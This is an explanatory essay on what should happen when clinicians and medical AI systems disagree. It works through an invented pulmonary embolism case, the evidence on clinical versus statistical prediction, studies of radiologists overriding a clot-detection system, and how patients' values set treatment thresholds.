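# When Doctors and AI Systems Disagree: Should the Clinician's Judgement Prevail?

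## What it means for a clinician and an AI system to conflict

Clinicians are the doctors, nurses and other health professionals who treat patients and answer for their care. They increasingly work with AI systems, which in medicine are software that takes in patient data and produces a diagnosis, an estimate of risk or a recommended treatment. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are one kind. A clinician and an AI system conflict when the system's output differs from what the clinician would otherwise do. Professional bodies, lawmakers and philosophers have proposed ways of handling such conflicts, but their proposals are hard to compare without applying them to a case.

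*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives an example of such a conflict. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing and new ones from forming. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

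The case and PE-TER are invented, but the medical dilemma is real. Pozzi and colleagues, who drafted the story with help from clinical experts, know of AI systems that help diagnose such clots but of none that chooses the treatment. Acute pulmonary embolism kills as many as 30% of untreated patients, though that figure covers clots of every size. Anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding, especially in patients like this one. Some studies suggest that very small clots do not always need treatment, but the evidence is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. In the story, PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years, so Dr Parker cannot dismiss it as untested.

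Pozzi and colleagues use "disagreement" only for an output that diverges from the clinician's preferred course. The word is a convenience, since PE-TER has no opinion about the patient. Such divergences also occur outside philosophy papers. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of common acute complaints in which the physician's and the AI system's recommendations differed in 199 cases.

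### What the two can differ about

Part of the conflict may come from Dr Parker and PE-TER having different evidence. PE-TER might work mainly from the CT scan, perhaps with the patient's record as well. Dr Parker has seen the patient, who looks stable and alert, and has heard the patient talk. This is a disagreement about what the evidence is, and in principle it shrinks once the side that lacked information receives it. It need not lead to different treatments. One assessor might rely on laboratory results and another on the patient's expressions of pain, and both might choose the same drug.

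Even if PE-TER had all the information Dr Parker has, including the old bleeds, the two could still disagree about how much weight to give a history of bleeding against a small clot. Pozzi and colleagues point out that doctors have no objective baseline for how much risk is acceptable, and that both recommendations in the story are cautious, since anticoagulation guards against the clot and monitoring guards against a haemorrhage. More facts about this patient would not settle a disagreement over how to weigh these risks, though better studies of what happens to people with small clots might narrow it.

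The decision also depends on what matters to the patient, who in the story has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and is worried about taking them again. The worry is clinical information, because it suggests that the drug has gone badly before, and it also shows Dr Parker which outcome the patient most wants to avoid. Another patient with the same scan and kidney function might fear a second clot far more than a bleed and ask for the full dose. Research on clots can't establish which outcome a particular patient fears more, so somebody has to ask.

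In practice, these are easy to mistake for one another, as the story shows. To explain PE-TER's recommendation, Pozzi and colleagues suppose that the system compares the patient with stable, "otherwise healthy" patients who did best on a full dose. But Dr Parker's patient, a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding, is not otherwise healthy. If PE-TER had made that comparison, its recommendation would rest on a plain error about the evidence, and Dr Parker could set it aside without appealing to risk or values.

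Conflicts over diagnosis are easier to judge. Pozzi and Jongsma's short essay *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a second invented patient, aged 68, whose symptoms could point to a severe heart condition or to a less urgent stomach or bowel problem. The doctor suspects the less urgent problem and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. Here each diagnosis is either right or wrong, and further tests will probably show which, so researchers can measure the sensitivity and specificity of both parties over many such patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test, system or doctor correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it who are correctly cleared.

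Neither number fits PE-TER's advice very well. Everyone in the embolism case agrees that the clot is there, and the decision is between two dangers. Pozzi and colleagues therefore use the word "performance" instead of "accuracy" for treatment recommendations. The heart case also involves a choice of this kind. A doctor and a system that both put the chance of a cardiac event at one in ten could still differ about whether that is enough to admit someone.

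### Deference, override and two sorts of authority

Dr Parker defers to PE-TER if she adopts its recommendation in place of her own judgement. She overrides it if she acts against its output, for example by sending the patient to a monitored bed with no drug. She does neither if she treats the output as one more piece of evidence. Pozzi and colleagues imagine her doing this when the recommendation prompts her to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants, which has a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

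Whether a clinician has deferred to an AI system depends on the reasoning behind her decision, which the prescription alone does not reveal. If Dr Parker reconsidered the scan and the history and concluded that the full dose was right, she would write the same order as a colleague who had simply copied the AI's recommendation, but only the colleague would have deferred. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives the name "AI preemptionism" to the view that users should defer in this way to a sufficiently reliable system, letting its outputs replace their own reasons and not just supplement them.

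Such a principle relies on the idea of epistemic authority. A source has this authority on a question when it is so reliable that other people have reason to believe it over their own assessment. Applbaum (2017), in *The Idea of Legitimate Authority in the Practice of Medicine*, treats doctors as epistemic authorities for their patients. A patient who cannot evaluate a medical claim still has reason to believe it because the doctor makes it. Some philosophers define the idea more strongly. Pozzi and colleagues quote the philosopher Arnon Keren, who holds that an authority's word also gives the listener a reason to disregard other relevant evidence. Whether software can have epistemic authority is disputed. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that high predictive accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise.

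Final authority is the right to make the decision, and the person who holds it need not be the most reliable judge. Applbaum compares the doctor to a weather forecaster. Someone who ignores the forecaster's advice to carry an umbrella will probably get wet, but has broken no duty to the forecaster, and the radio station may not force an umbrella on anyone. Similarly, a patient who ignores a doctor's instruction to take a medicine will probably stay ill, and the doctor very likely knew better, but the decision was still the patient's to make.

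If researchers showed that PE-TER chose better than Dr Parker in most cases like this one, she would have a strong reason to believe its output, but this would not give the system or the company behind it the right to decide. A clinician who has that right should still consider the output. She can use her final authority to defer to the system, and sometimes she should. Asking whether the clinician's judgement should prevail therefore combines two questions: who gets to decide, and how far that person should trust her own assessment when the output contradicts it.

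Applbaum is defending the patient's freedom, however, so his reasoning does not give the decision to doctors. Neither Dr Parker nor PE-TER may force anticoagulants on an unwilling patient. When professional bodies say that a clinician has final authority, they must mean authority to decide what to do with the system's output, subject to the patient's consent. Applbaum limits what patients can demand, since a doctor need not provide futile care and must not provide harmful care. He also thinks that hospitals and medical associations can legitimately govern individual doctors, in some circumstances even doctors who never agreed to it. If he is right, a hospital could conceivably set rules for when Dr Parker must follow PE-TER or call a colleague, and her authority would be final only within those rules.

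### Four answers

The literature offers four answers to a conflict like Dr Parker's. One is that the clinician should follow the system, because its judgement is at least as reliable as hers. Another lets the clinician overrule the system, so that a human stays in control of the decision and responsible for it. A third is to bring in a second clinician whenever the first disagrees with the system. Pozzi and colleagues reject all three as general policies and conclude that no standard rule will work, because conflicts have too many different sources.

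Professional bodies have mostly sided with the clinician. They usually call for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the system's output and can reject it before it takes effect. The World Medical Association asks for a stricter "physician-in-the-loop" in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), under which a licensed physician must review every output and keep final authority over it before it affects a patient's care. The World Health Professions Alliance, which represents 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists, wants final clinical authority to rest with licensed health professionals generally, according to its *EB158 Individual Statement* to the World Health Organization's executive board. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool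 and never an autonomous decision-maker (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*).

The European Union's AI Act likewise requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, but it does not require them to do so. If Dr Parker reviewed PE-TER's recommendation, found it persuasive and prescribed the full dose, she would be using her final authority just as fully as if she had refused.

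Not everyone in medicine accepts this arrangement. In August 2026 JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, co-written by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser. The paper argues that AI working alone is likely to give better care than physicians, with or without its help, in cognitive tasks such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing a treatment. It also argues that having a human check for the system's errors will probably make the results worse. In the same week the American Medical Association released a framework that keeps doctors at the centre of care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

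### The argument for the clinician

Those who believe the clinician should have the final say seldom set out their reasoning in one place. Their argument, drawn from professional statements and the philosophical literature, is roughly as follows.

1. The clinician has relevant information that the system lacks, and uses it well.
2. The right choice depends on the patient's values, mental state and culture, which the clinician grasps better than the system does.
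3. Whoever answers for a decision should make it.
4. Giving the clinician the last word leaves patients at least as well off.
5. Clinicians really judge for themselves and do not merely approve the output.

Therefore, when a clinician and an AI system conflict, the clinician's judgement should prevail.

The premises about information and the patient's values are claims about who is better placed to judge. Dr Parker's impression of a stable, alert patient belongs under information, and the patient's fear of another bad experience with anticoagulants belongs mostly under values. Whyte appeals to both when he says that patients deserve care guided by "a physician who understands their individual needs". The information premise needs the words "and uses it well" because a doctor can know more about a patient than any system does and still draw the wrong conclusion.

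Responsibility is a different kind of reason to favour the clinician, because it concerns the right to decide. Someone could accept it and still grant that PE-TER is better at assessing small clots. The argument also depends on the clinician being answerable for the outcome. The World Medical Association holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy must always lie with the physician, although it wants developers, hospitals and regulators to share accountability.

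Emanuel and his co-authors most directly deny the premise that patients are at least as well off when the clinician has the last word. This premise is about results across many patients, so a single override by Dr Parker, good or bad, would not settle whether it is true. The premise also doesn't specify the alternative to giving the clinician the last word. The alternative might be a system acting alone or a rule that sends every conflict to a second doctor, and the premise could be true for one and false for the other.

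The last premise is easy to overlook because the professional statements tend to take it for granted. Someone who thinks Dr Parker should decide because of what she has seen and heard in the examination room is assuming that she will use that knowledge when PE-TER makes a recommendation. If she signs whatever PE-TER produces, she still formally holds final authority and is still accountable for the result, but her knowledge of the patient plays no part in the choice of treatment.

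## Contextual judgement: what the clinician knows and the system does not

Contextual judgement uses facts about a particular patient and situation that a general rule or model does not take into account, such as Dr Parker's impression that her patient is stable. The first premise of the argument for the clinician is that she has such facts and uses them well.

It is hard to dispute that clinicians know things about a patient that an AI system does not. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used AI tools that analyse pictures of skin. One GP said that "AI can't put the lesion into the context of the patient". A melanographer, a technician who photographs skin, listed what the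 software misses: how long the mark has been there, whether it comes and goes, whether it feels rough or soft, and whether it itches or hurts. A dermatologist complained that the software looks at an image, while doctors look at a patient who may have a hundred lesions and several risk factors.

Patients also tell clinicians things that no form asks about. Pozzi and colleagues argue that people describe illness in their own ways, and that some of these descriptions fit none of the diagnostic categories available to an AI system. Other facts would fit a category but were never recorded. A patient may have stopped taking a drug that the chart still lists, or had a serious bleed at a hospital whose files nobody requested.

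Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning clinicians use it but can't fully put it into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks worse than an hour ago before any measurement has changed. She can't enter that impression as a number and may struggle to explain it to a colleague, but it might still be a good reason to call a doctor.

Clinicians can also recognise when a patient is very different from those in a system's training data. The system may be less accurate for such a patient. A doctor who knows that her patient has a rare clotting disorder has reason to doubt a recommendation based on data from thousands of people without it, even if she can't say what the right recommendation would be.

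This is good evidence that clinicians have extra information, but weaker evidence that they use it well. Partridge and colleagues recruited interviewees largely through their own professional contacts, and what clinicians believe about their decisions may differ from what improves them. Some interviewees also had doubts about colleagues. One dermatologist said that inexperienced clinicians tend to "get stuck on one feature", even with the whole patient in front of them.

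### Meehl's challenge

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, doubted that experts make good use of what they know. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in her head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

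One early study gave experts the kind of advantage that Dr Parker has. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from one aptitude test and their high school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, notes from a first interview, and an interview of their own. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades worse.

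Wittman's 1941 study helps explain how this could happen. She used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and compared its predictions with those psychiatrists made at a staff conference. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right outcome category, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists. Yet many of the scale's items were themselves clinical impressions, some of them quite speculative. This suggests that the psychiatrists made informative observations but combined them poorly.

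*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later reported a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. A gap counted as substantial if, for example, the clinician was right 50% of the time and the formula 60%.

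Grove and Meehl add that in most of these studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and that in no study did the formula have more. Training and experience made little or no difference to how the clinicians compared with the formula. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews. This is the most awkward finding for the first premise, because interviews are supposed to supply much of the contextual information.

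These results don't fully apply to Dr Parker. Many of the 136 studies were about subjects such as parole, success in a job or the bankruptcy of firms, and researchers could only include tasks for which somebody had built a formula and recorded the outcomes. The studies also compared an expert's unaided judgement with a formula's output. A clinician who sees the output first, accepts it most of the time and departs from it only when she knows something the system doesn't is doing a different job, and might do it better.

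Defenders of clinical judgement often object that statistics describe groups, whereas a doctor treats one unique person. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a patient whose physician recommends a risky operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die, and the physician replies that percentages are irrelevant because the patient is unique. Nobody should accept that answer, because the physician doesn't know whether this patient will live, which makes the percentages the best guide available.

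They concede that uniqueness raises one real difficulty, which statisticians call the reference class problem. Dr Parker's patient belongs to several groups, including people with small clots, 75-year-olds with kidney disease, and people who have bled from the gut. The risk of another bleed differs from group to group, and no formula can identify the right group for every purpose. A clinician who thinks that PE-TER has compared her patient with the wrong people is therefore making a sensible statistical objection.

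Grove and Meehl are less worried that a formula might fail in a new clinic. They argue that a formula that beat clinicians by a wide margin in several places would probably lose some accuracy elsewhere but keep its lead. They support this with mathematical results showing that simple formulas predict well even with crude or scrambled weights. This is a good defence of an equation with a handful of variables, but it is much less reassuring about a neural network that reads scans, because the results don't cover models with a vast number of interacting weights.

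### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should ignore the formula. Suppose an equation predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would now bet that he will stay at home, even though the equation has a good record. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and the people who built it may never have come across one in their data.

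The example works because the fact is easy to verify and nearly settles the question. Clinicians do encounter such facts. If Dr Parker discovered that the scan belonged to another patient, or that this patient was due for brain surgery in the morning, she would be right to set aside a recommendation for a full dose of anticoagulants, however well PE-TER had performed.

Most of what she knows is less decisive. Kidney disease and old bleeds are common enough for a model to include, so they are poor examples of broken legs unless she has checked that PE-TER left them out. The patient's stable appearance is relevant, but many stable patients have dangerous clots. If she departed from the system over every such observation, she would soon be combining evidence in her head again, as Meehl's experts did when they lost their advantage.

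Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made this criticism in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They accepted that an expert who could spot real exceptions would beat a formula that couldn't. But they thought experts who are free to depart from the formula find too many exceptions, and so spoil more predictions than they correct. They suggested that clinicians who overrode a formula more sparingly might do better than the formula, and noted that researchers had not properly tested this.

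### When an override helps

Their criticism can be turned into a test. Suppose a system chooses between two options, such as "clot" and "no clot", and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians override it in 150 cases. The system is wrong in 60 of these and right in the other 90.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians override | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Clinicians accept | 810 | 40 | 850 |
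| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

With only two options, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. The clinicians therefore correct 60 errors and introduce 90. This leaves 870 correct decisions, 30 fewer than the system would have made alone.

These clinicians catch 60 of the system's 100 mistakes, far more than the 15 or so they would have caught by picking 150 cases at random. They still do harm on balance, because the system makes so few mistakes that even their well-informed suspicions are more often wrong than right.

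In general, if *q* is the share of overridden cases in which the system was wrong, clinicians who override *n* cases correct *nq* errors and introduce *n*(1 − *q*), so the number of right decisions changes by *n*(2*q* − 1). This is positive only if *q* is more than one half, and in the example *q* is 40%. Neither party's overall accuracy appears in the formula, so a clinician who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve on its decisions, provided she overrides it only in cases where it is probably wrong.

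So far the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that missing a clot does four times as much harm as treating a patient who has none. If the system reports no clot and the clinician treats anyway, she prevents four units of harm when she is right and causes one when she is wrong. Overriding the system is then worthwhile if 4*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means *q* must be above 20%. If the system reports a clot and she dismisses it, she prevents one unit of harm when she is right and causes four when she is wrong, so *q* must be above 80%.

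The same record of overrides can therefore be good or bad, depending on whether the clinicians gave or withheld treatment. If they had used all 150 overrides in the example to give treatment, they would have prevented 240 units of harm and caused 90. If they had used all 150 to withhold it, they would have prevented 60 units and caused 360.

The 20% figure is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. A clinician who dismisses a clot therefore needs to be more than 80% sure that there isn't one (100% minus the threshold). Both figures depend on how someone weighs the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of an untreated clot, so neither is a purely medical fact.

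Overriding is harder to justify when there are more than two options. PE-TER could recommend a full dose, a short course or no drug, and a clinician who correctly rejects a full dose might pick the wrong one of the other two. If she picks correctly half the time when the system is wrong, and all mistakes are equally bad, her overrides improve results only if the system is wrong in more than two-thirds of the cases she overrides.

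Grove and Meehl thought that a clinic could check a formula cheaply by having somebody tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A hospital could tally its overrides in the same way, though it would often need far more cases to collect a useful number of overrides. It would also need to find out whether the clinician or the system was right, but when a clinician has withheld a drug, nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient on it.

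### Radiologists who overruled a clot detector

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines overrides in ordinary hospital practice. It covers 117,063 chest scans ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism and read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of one American health system. Between August 2019 and July 2022, the sites introduced an AI system, a neural network trained on more than 15,000 scans, which labels each new scan as showing an embolism or not. When it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious area. The radiologist then makes the diagnosis.

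The researchers had the system's output for 53,880 scans, and the radiologist agreed with it on 96.7% of them. In 1.7% of scans the radiologist dismissed a clot that the system had flagged, and in 1.6% the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the system had not flagged. The two disagreed on just under 1,800 scans, or about one in 30, so evidence about overrides can build up slowly.

To see how disagreements turned out, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had a second scan within 30 days. Only 1,375 of 35,896 did. Their reported percentages imply that the clinician and the AI system had disagreed about the first scan for just 74 of these patients.

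| First scan | Patients | Second scan: both find no clot | Second scan: both find a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist finds a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 26 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the system found a clot | 26 | 17 | 8 | 1 |

When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the system had not flagged, a radiologist diagnosed a clot again on the second scan in 22 of 48 cases (46%). When the radiologist had dismissed the system's flag, both the radiologist and the system judged the second scan clear in 17 of 26 cases (65%). Suppose each second scan revealed the truth about the first. If a missed clot and an unnecessary treatment mattered equally, the threshold for following the radiologist would be 50%, which the added diagnoses would narrowly miss and the dismissals would meet. If a missed clot mattered four times as much, the threshold would be 20%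 for added diagnoses, which they would easily meet, and 80% for dismissals, which they would miss.

However, a second scan is a poor guide to whether the first was read correctly. Doctors usually treat the clots they diagnose, and clots dissolve. Even when the radiologist and the system had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second in only 36.1% of cases. A clear second scan therefore does not prove that a radiologist who added a diagnosis was wrong. Likewise, if a radiologist dismissed the system's flag and a clot appeared on the second scan, it could have formed after the first.

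The rescanned patients were also unusual. Doctors ordered another scan for about 9% of the patients whom only the radiologist had diagnosed, compared with under 4% of patients overall, perhaps because these cases were more complicated or because the disagreement worried someone. The second reading was not independent of the first, because the radiologist could have read the earlier report and the software may have repeated the same mistake, which might explain the 15 patients in whom radiologists found a clot twice and the system never did. The follow-up scans therefore give some support to overrides in both directions, but they don't show how many were correct.

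The study is more informative about how much overriding depends on the radiologist. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the system flagged, while others accepted nearly all. If overrides came mainly from special facts about patients, radiologists with similar patients should override at similar rates. Some of the variation must be chance, since the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and the system flagged about one in ten. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the flags and male radiologists 18.0%, which is hard to explain by differences in their patients' conditions.

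Radiologists who seldom opened the system's highlighted image, in about 8% of alerts, rejected 19% of its flags, as did those who opened it most often, in about 45% of alerts. Those in between, who opened it in about 26%, rejected only 9%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who seldom opened the image were bypassing the system, while those who opened it most often were checking it carefully. If so, a hospital could not distinguish the two groups by their override rates alone.

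Radiologists also dismissed a smaller share of flagged clots over time, from about 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second. The data fit two explanations, either that radiologists learned the system was usually right or that they stopped checking it properly, which would be automation bias.

A radiologist and an image-reading system look at mostly the same thing, so this study is a better test of image reading than of judgement that draws on knowing the patient. The radiologist may know why another doctor ordered the scan, but usually hasn't met the patient. Someone who believes in contextual judgement could reasonably ask for evidence about doctors who have met their patients.

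### Doctors who departed from guidelines and risk models

Two studies by economists come closer to this, though the doctors in them did not see an AI system's output. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2020), by Jason Abaluck, Leila Agha and colleagues, examines the treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. Guidelines recommend anticoagulants based on a simple stroke-risk score, but doctors often depart from them. The researchers used records from the US veterans' health service to see who received the drugs, and data from randomised trials to estimate which patients benefit most.

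If doctors departed from the guideline because they could tell who would benefit, they should have given the drugs to the patients with more to gain. The differences in benefit that the researchers could measure did not justify the departures, and the researchers estimated that stricter adherence would prevent more strokes. But their method can't account for reasons that aren't in the data. A patient who falls every week, or who has refused the drug, looks in the records like any other untreated patient.

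Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer addressed hidden reasons more directly in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model on emergency department visits to predict which patients would test positive for a blocked heart artery, and compared its predictions with doctors' testing decisions. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and those tests seldom led to useful treatment. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested.

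If the doctors had skipped those tests for good reasons that the model couldn't detect, the untested patients should have been fine afterwards. But many went on to have serious heart problems, and some died. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts, because doctors on some shifts tested more patients than those on others, largely regardless of which patients arrived. High-risk patients did better if they arrived on a shift with more testing, but low-risk patients did not.

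Their explanation of the errors is a problem for the first premise. The doctors had the information, as the premise says, because they learn about symptoms from talking to patients. But they seemed to rely on too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to striking symptoms that fit the textbook heart attack, such as chest pain.

Both studies are about averages, so neither shows that every departure was a mistake. A doctor who left a high-risk patient untested because the patient was dying of cancer may have been right. But the studies do undermine the assumption that a departure had a good reason merely because the doctor saw the patient in person.

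### Is the gap closing?

Some of the clinician's advantage exists only because people have chosen to give the system limited information. A model that reads a single scan has no information about the patient's old bleeds, but its developers could connect it to the full record. Newer AI systems can process text, images and sound together, and some hospitals already use software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. A version of PE-TER with access to the full record and the consultation audio would have picked up the patient's worry about anticoagulants when Dr Parker did.

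Large language models also weaken the broken-leg argument. Meehl's equation had no variable for a broken leg, so a person had to account for it. If Dr Parker typed that the patient was due for brain surgery in the morning, a language model could connect this with the danger of bleeding, even if no patient in its training data had been in quite the same position. The lack of a variable is therefore no longer enough reason to prefer the clinician's judgement, though whether the model would give the fact the right weight still has to be tested.

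A fuller record would still have gaps. Clinicians write most of it, so a system that had all of it would still depend largely on what earlier clinicians noticed and recorded, including their mistakes. A camera may capture how someone breathes, but it can't press on an abdomen or feel whether a mole is rough. Patients may also keep quiet about drinking or violence at home when they know a machine is recording.

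A clinician can supply some of the missing information by examining the patient and entering what she finds. Grove and Meehl accepted that formulas could include a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient was "withdrawn", as Wittman's scale did in 1941. Dr Parker would then remain indispensable at the bedside, while the system combined her observations with everything else. Her knowledge of the patient would be a reason to want her evidence, but giving her the final decision as well would require a further argument.

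It would be hard to run a busy emergency department entirely this way. Dr Parker would have to know which of her impressions were worth entering, and she might not be able to describe the most useful ones. The system could prompt her with questions, but only about possibilities it had some reason to consider. If the scan had been filed under the wrong name, the first sign might be that her patient had a scar on his chest, while the patient in the images had never had an operation.

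## Patient preferences and who speaks for them

The second premise of the argument for the clinician is that the right choice depends on the patient's values, mental state and culture, and that the clinician understands these better than the system does. The first claim is easy to establish for values, because even a perfectly accurate prediction does not settle which treatment to choose. For example, whether a given risk of a clot justifies a drug that can cause bleeding depends on how bad the patient considers each outcome.

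### From a probability to a treatment

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, turned this idea into a formula in 1975, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*. Imagine a doctor who must decide whether to treat and has no further tests to order. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment brings a gain of *B* with probability *p* and a loss of *H* with probability 1 − *p*. The doctor should treat when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as:

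*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. In the earlier example, where missing a clot did four times as much harm as treating a patient who had none, *B* was 4 and *H* was 1, so the threshold was 20%.

Two patients each have an 8% chance of a clot. For the first, *B* is 19 and *H* is 1, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and the doctor should treat. The second has had a bad bleed and dreads another, so *B* is 17 and *H* is 3. That patient's threshold is 3/20, or 15%, and the doctor should not treat.

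The fear of bleeding changes both numbers because the drug can cause a bleed whether or not the patient has a clot. Treating a clot is worth 20 units to each patient before subtracting the risk of a bleed, which counts as a harm of one unit for the first patient and three for the second. Among 100 people like the first patient, treatment would bring 152 units of benefit to the eight who have a clot and 92 units of harm to the rest. Among 100 people like the second, it would bring 136 units of benefit and 276 of harm.

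However, patients' values change the decision only when the risk is within a certain range. At a risk of 2%, neither patient should take the drug, and at 40%, both should. A clinician who rejects a recommendation because of her patient's values needs some idea of whether the risk falls between the two thresholds, and she may have to rely on the system's estimate to judge that.

Patients' values also affect whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added testing as an option, which replaces the single threshold with two. Below the lower threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above the upper one she should treat without testing, and in between she should test and act on the result. Both thresholds depend on the risks of the test and the treatment, and patients can differ in how much they mind each of these risks.

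### When the diagnosis is certain

Dr Parker's patient definitely has a clot, so a threshold for the probability of disease does not help here. Djulbegovic and colleagues adapted the formula for such cases. Their version compares the patient's risk of another clot without treatment with a threshold of *vh*/*r*, where *h* is the extra risk of bleeding that the drug causes, *r* is the proportion of clots it prevents, and *v* is how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a clot.

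Djulbegovic and colleagues worked this out using a trial of rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant, in people who had completed six to twelve months of treatment for a clot. Another clot formed in 42 of the 594 people on placebo (7.1%) and 8 of the 602 on rivaroxaban (1.3%), so the drug prevented about 81% of recurrent clots. They put the extra risk of bleeding at 4.8%. For someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold for treatment is a 5.9% risk of another clot, so a person with the average risk of 7.1% should keep taking the drug.

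The same trial supports opposite decisions for different patients, because they differ widely in how bad they consider a bleed compared with a clot. Most consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. Others would accept no extra bleeding. Someone who thought a bleed twice as bad as a clot would have a threshold of about 11.8%, and at average risk should stop the drug.

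These figures don't apply directly to Dr Parker's patient, whose clot is new. The risk of another clot is much higher in the first few months, and Djulbegovic and colleagues think any rational patient would take anticoagulants for at least three months unless there were an obvious reason not to, such as active bleeding. On their view, the patient's fear would not by itself justify monitoring without anticoagulants. Dr Parker would also need to rely on the small size of the clot, or on the kidney disease and old bleeds that make the drug more dangerous for this patient.

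### Systems with built-in values

If a system recommends a treatment instead of reporting a probability, somebody has already chosen a threshold for recommending it. The Australian bioethicist Rosalind McDougall examined the consequences in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatment options for people with cancer. Ranking treatments requires a view of what treatment is for. One patient may want to live as long as possible whatever the side effects, while another may prefer fewer months at home to more months in hospital.

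McDougall argues that if a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to paternalism, in which someone else decides what is good for the patient. Bioethicists helped to replace the old principle that "doctor knows best" with shared decision-making, in which the clinician and the patient choose together, and she fears that "computer knows best" could undo that. She wants developers to make these systems "value-flexible", so that they respond to each patient's goals, and thinks they could then encourage patients and clinicians to discuss values more openly than they do now.

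The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused giving evidence-based advice with making a decision, and had overlooked how machine learning could make treatment more personal. He is right that Watson could not give anyone chemotherapy, but advice can restrict a decision without making it. If a system ranks the gentlest treatment last and a busy oncologist discusses only the top two, the patient may never learn that it was available.

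Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, revisit this exchange and suggest a way to test who is right. Researchers who study patient decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that explain the options, already measure value-congruence, or how well a patient's choice fits their values. They could also measure it when doctors use an AI system. McDougall's fear would be justified if value-congruence were lower among those doctors' patients than among other patients.

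The problem also affects systems that only make diagnoses. A program that labels scans "clot" or "no clot" needs a cut-off, and moving the cut-off trades missed clots for false alarms. *Clinical Decisions Using AI Must Consider Patient Values* (2022), by Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and colleagues, objects to building in one cut-off for everybody, because patients differ over which error they would rather risk. It concludes that clinicians must find out what their patients value. A system that reported a probability would make it easier to act on those values, because the clinician and patient could choose their own cut-off.

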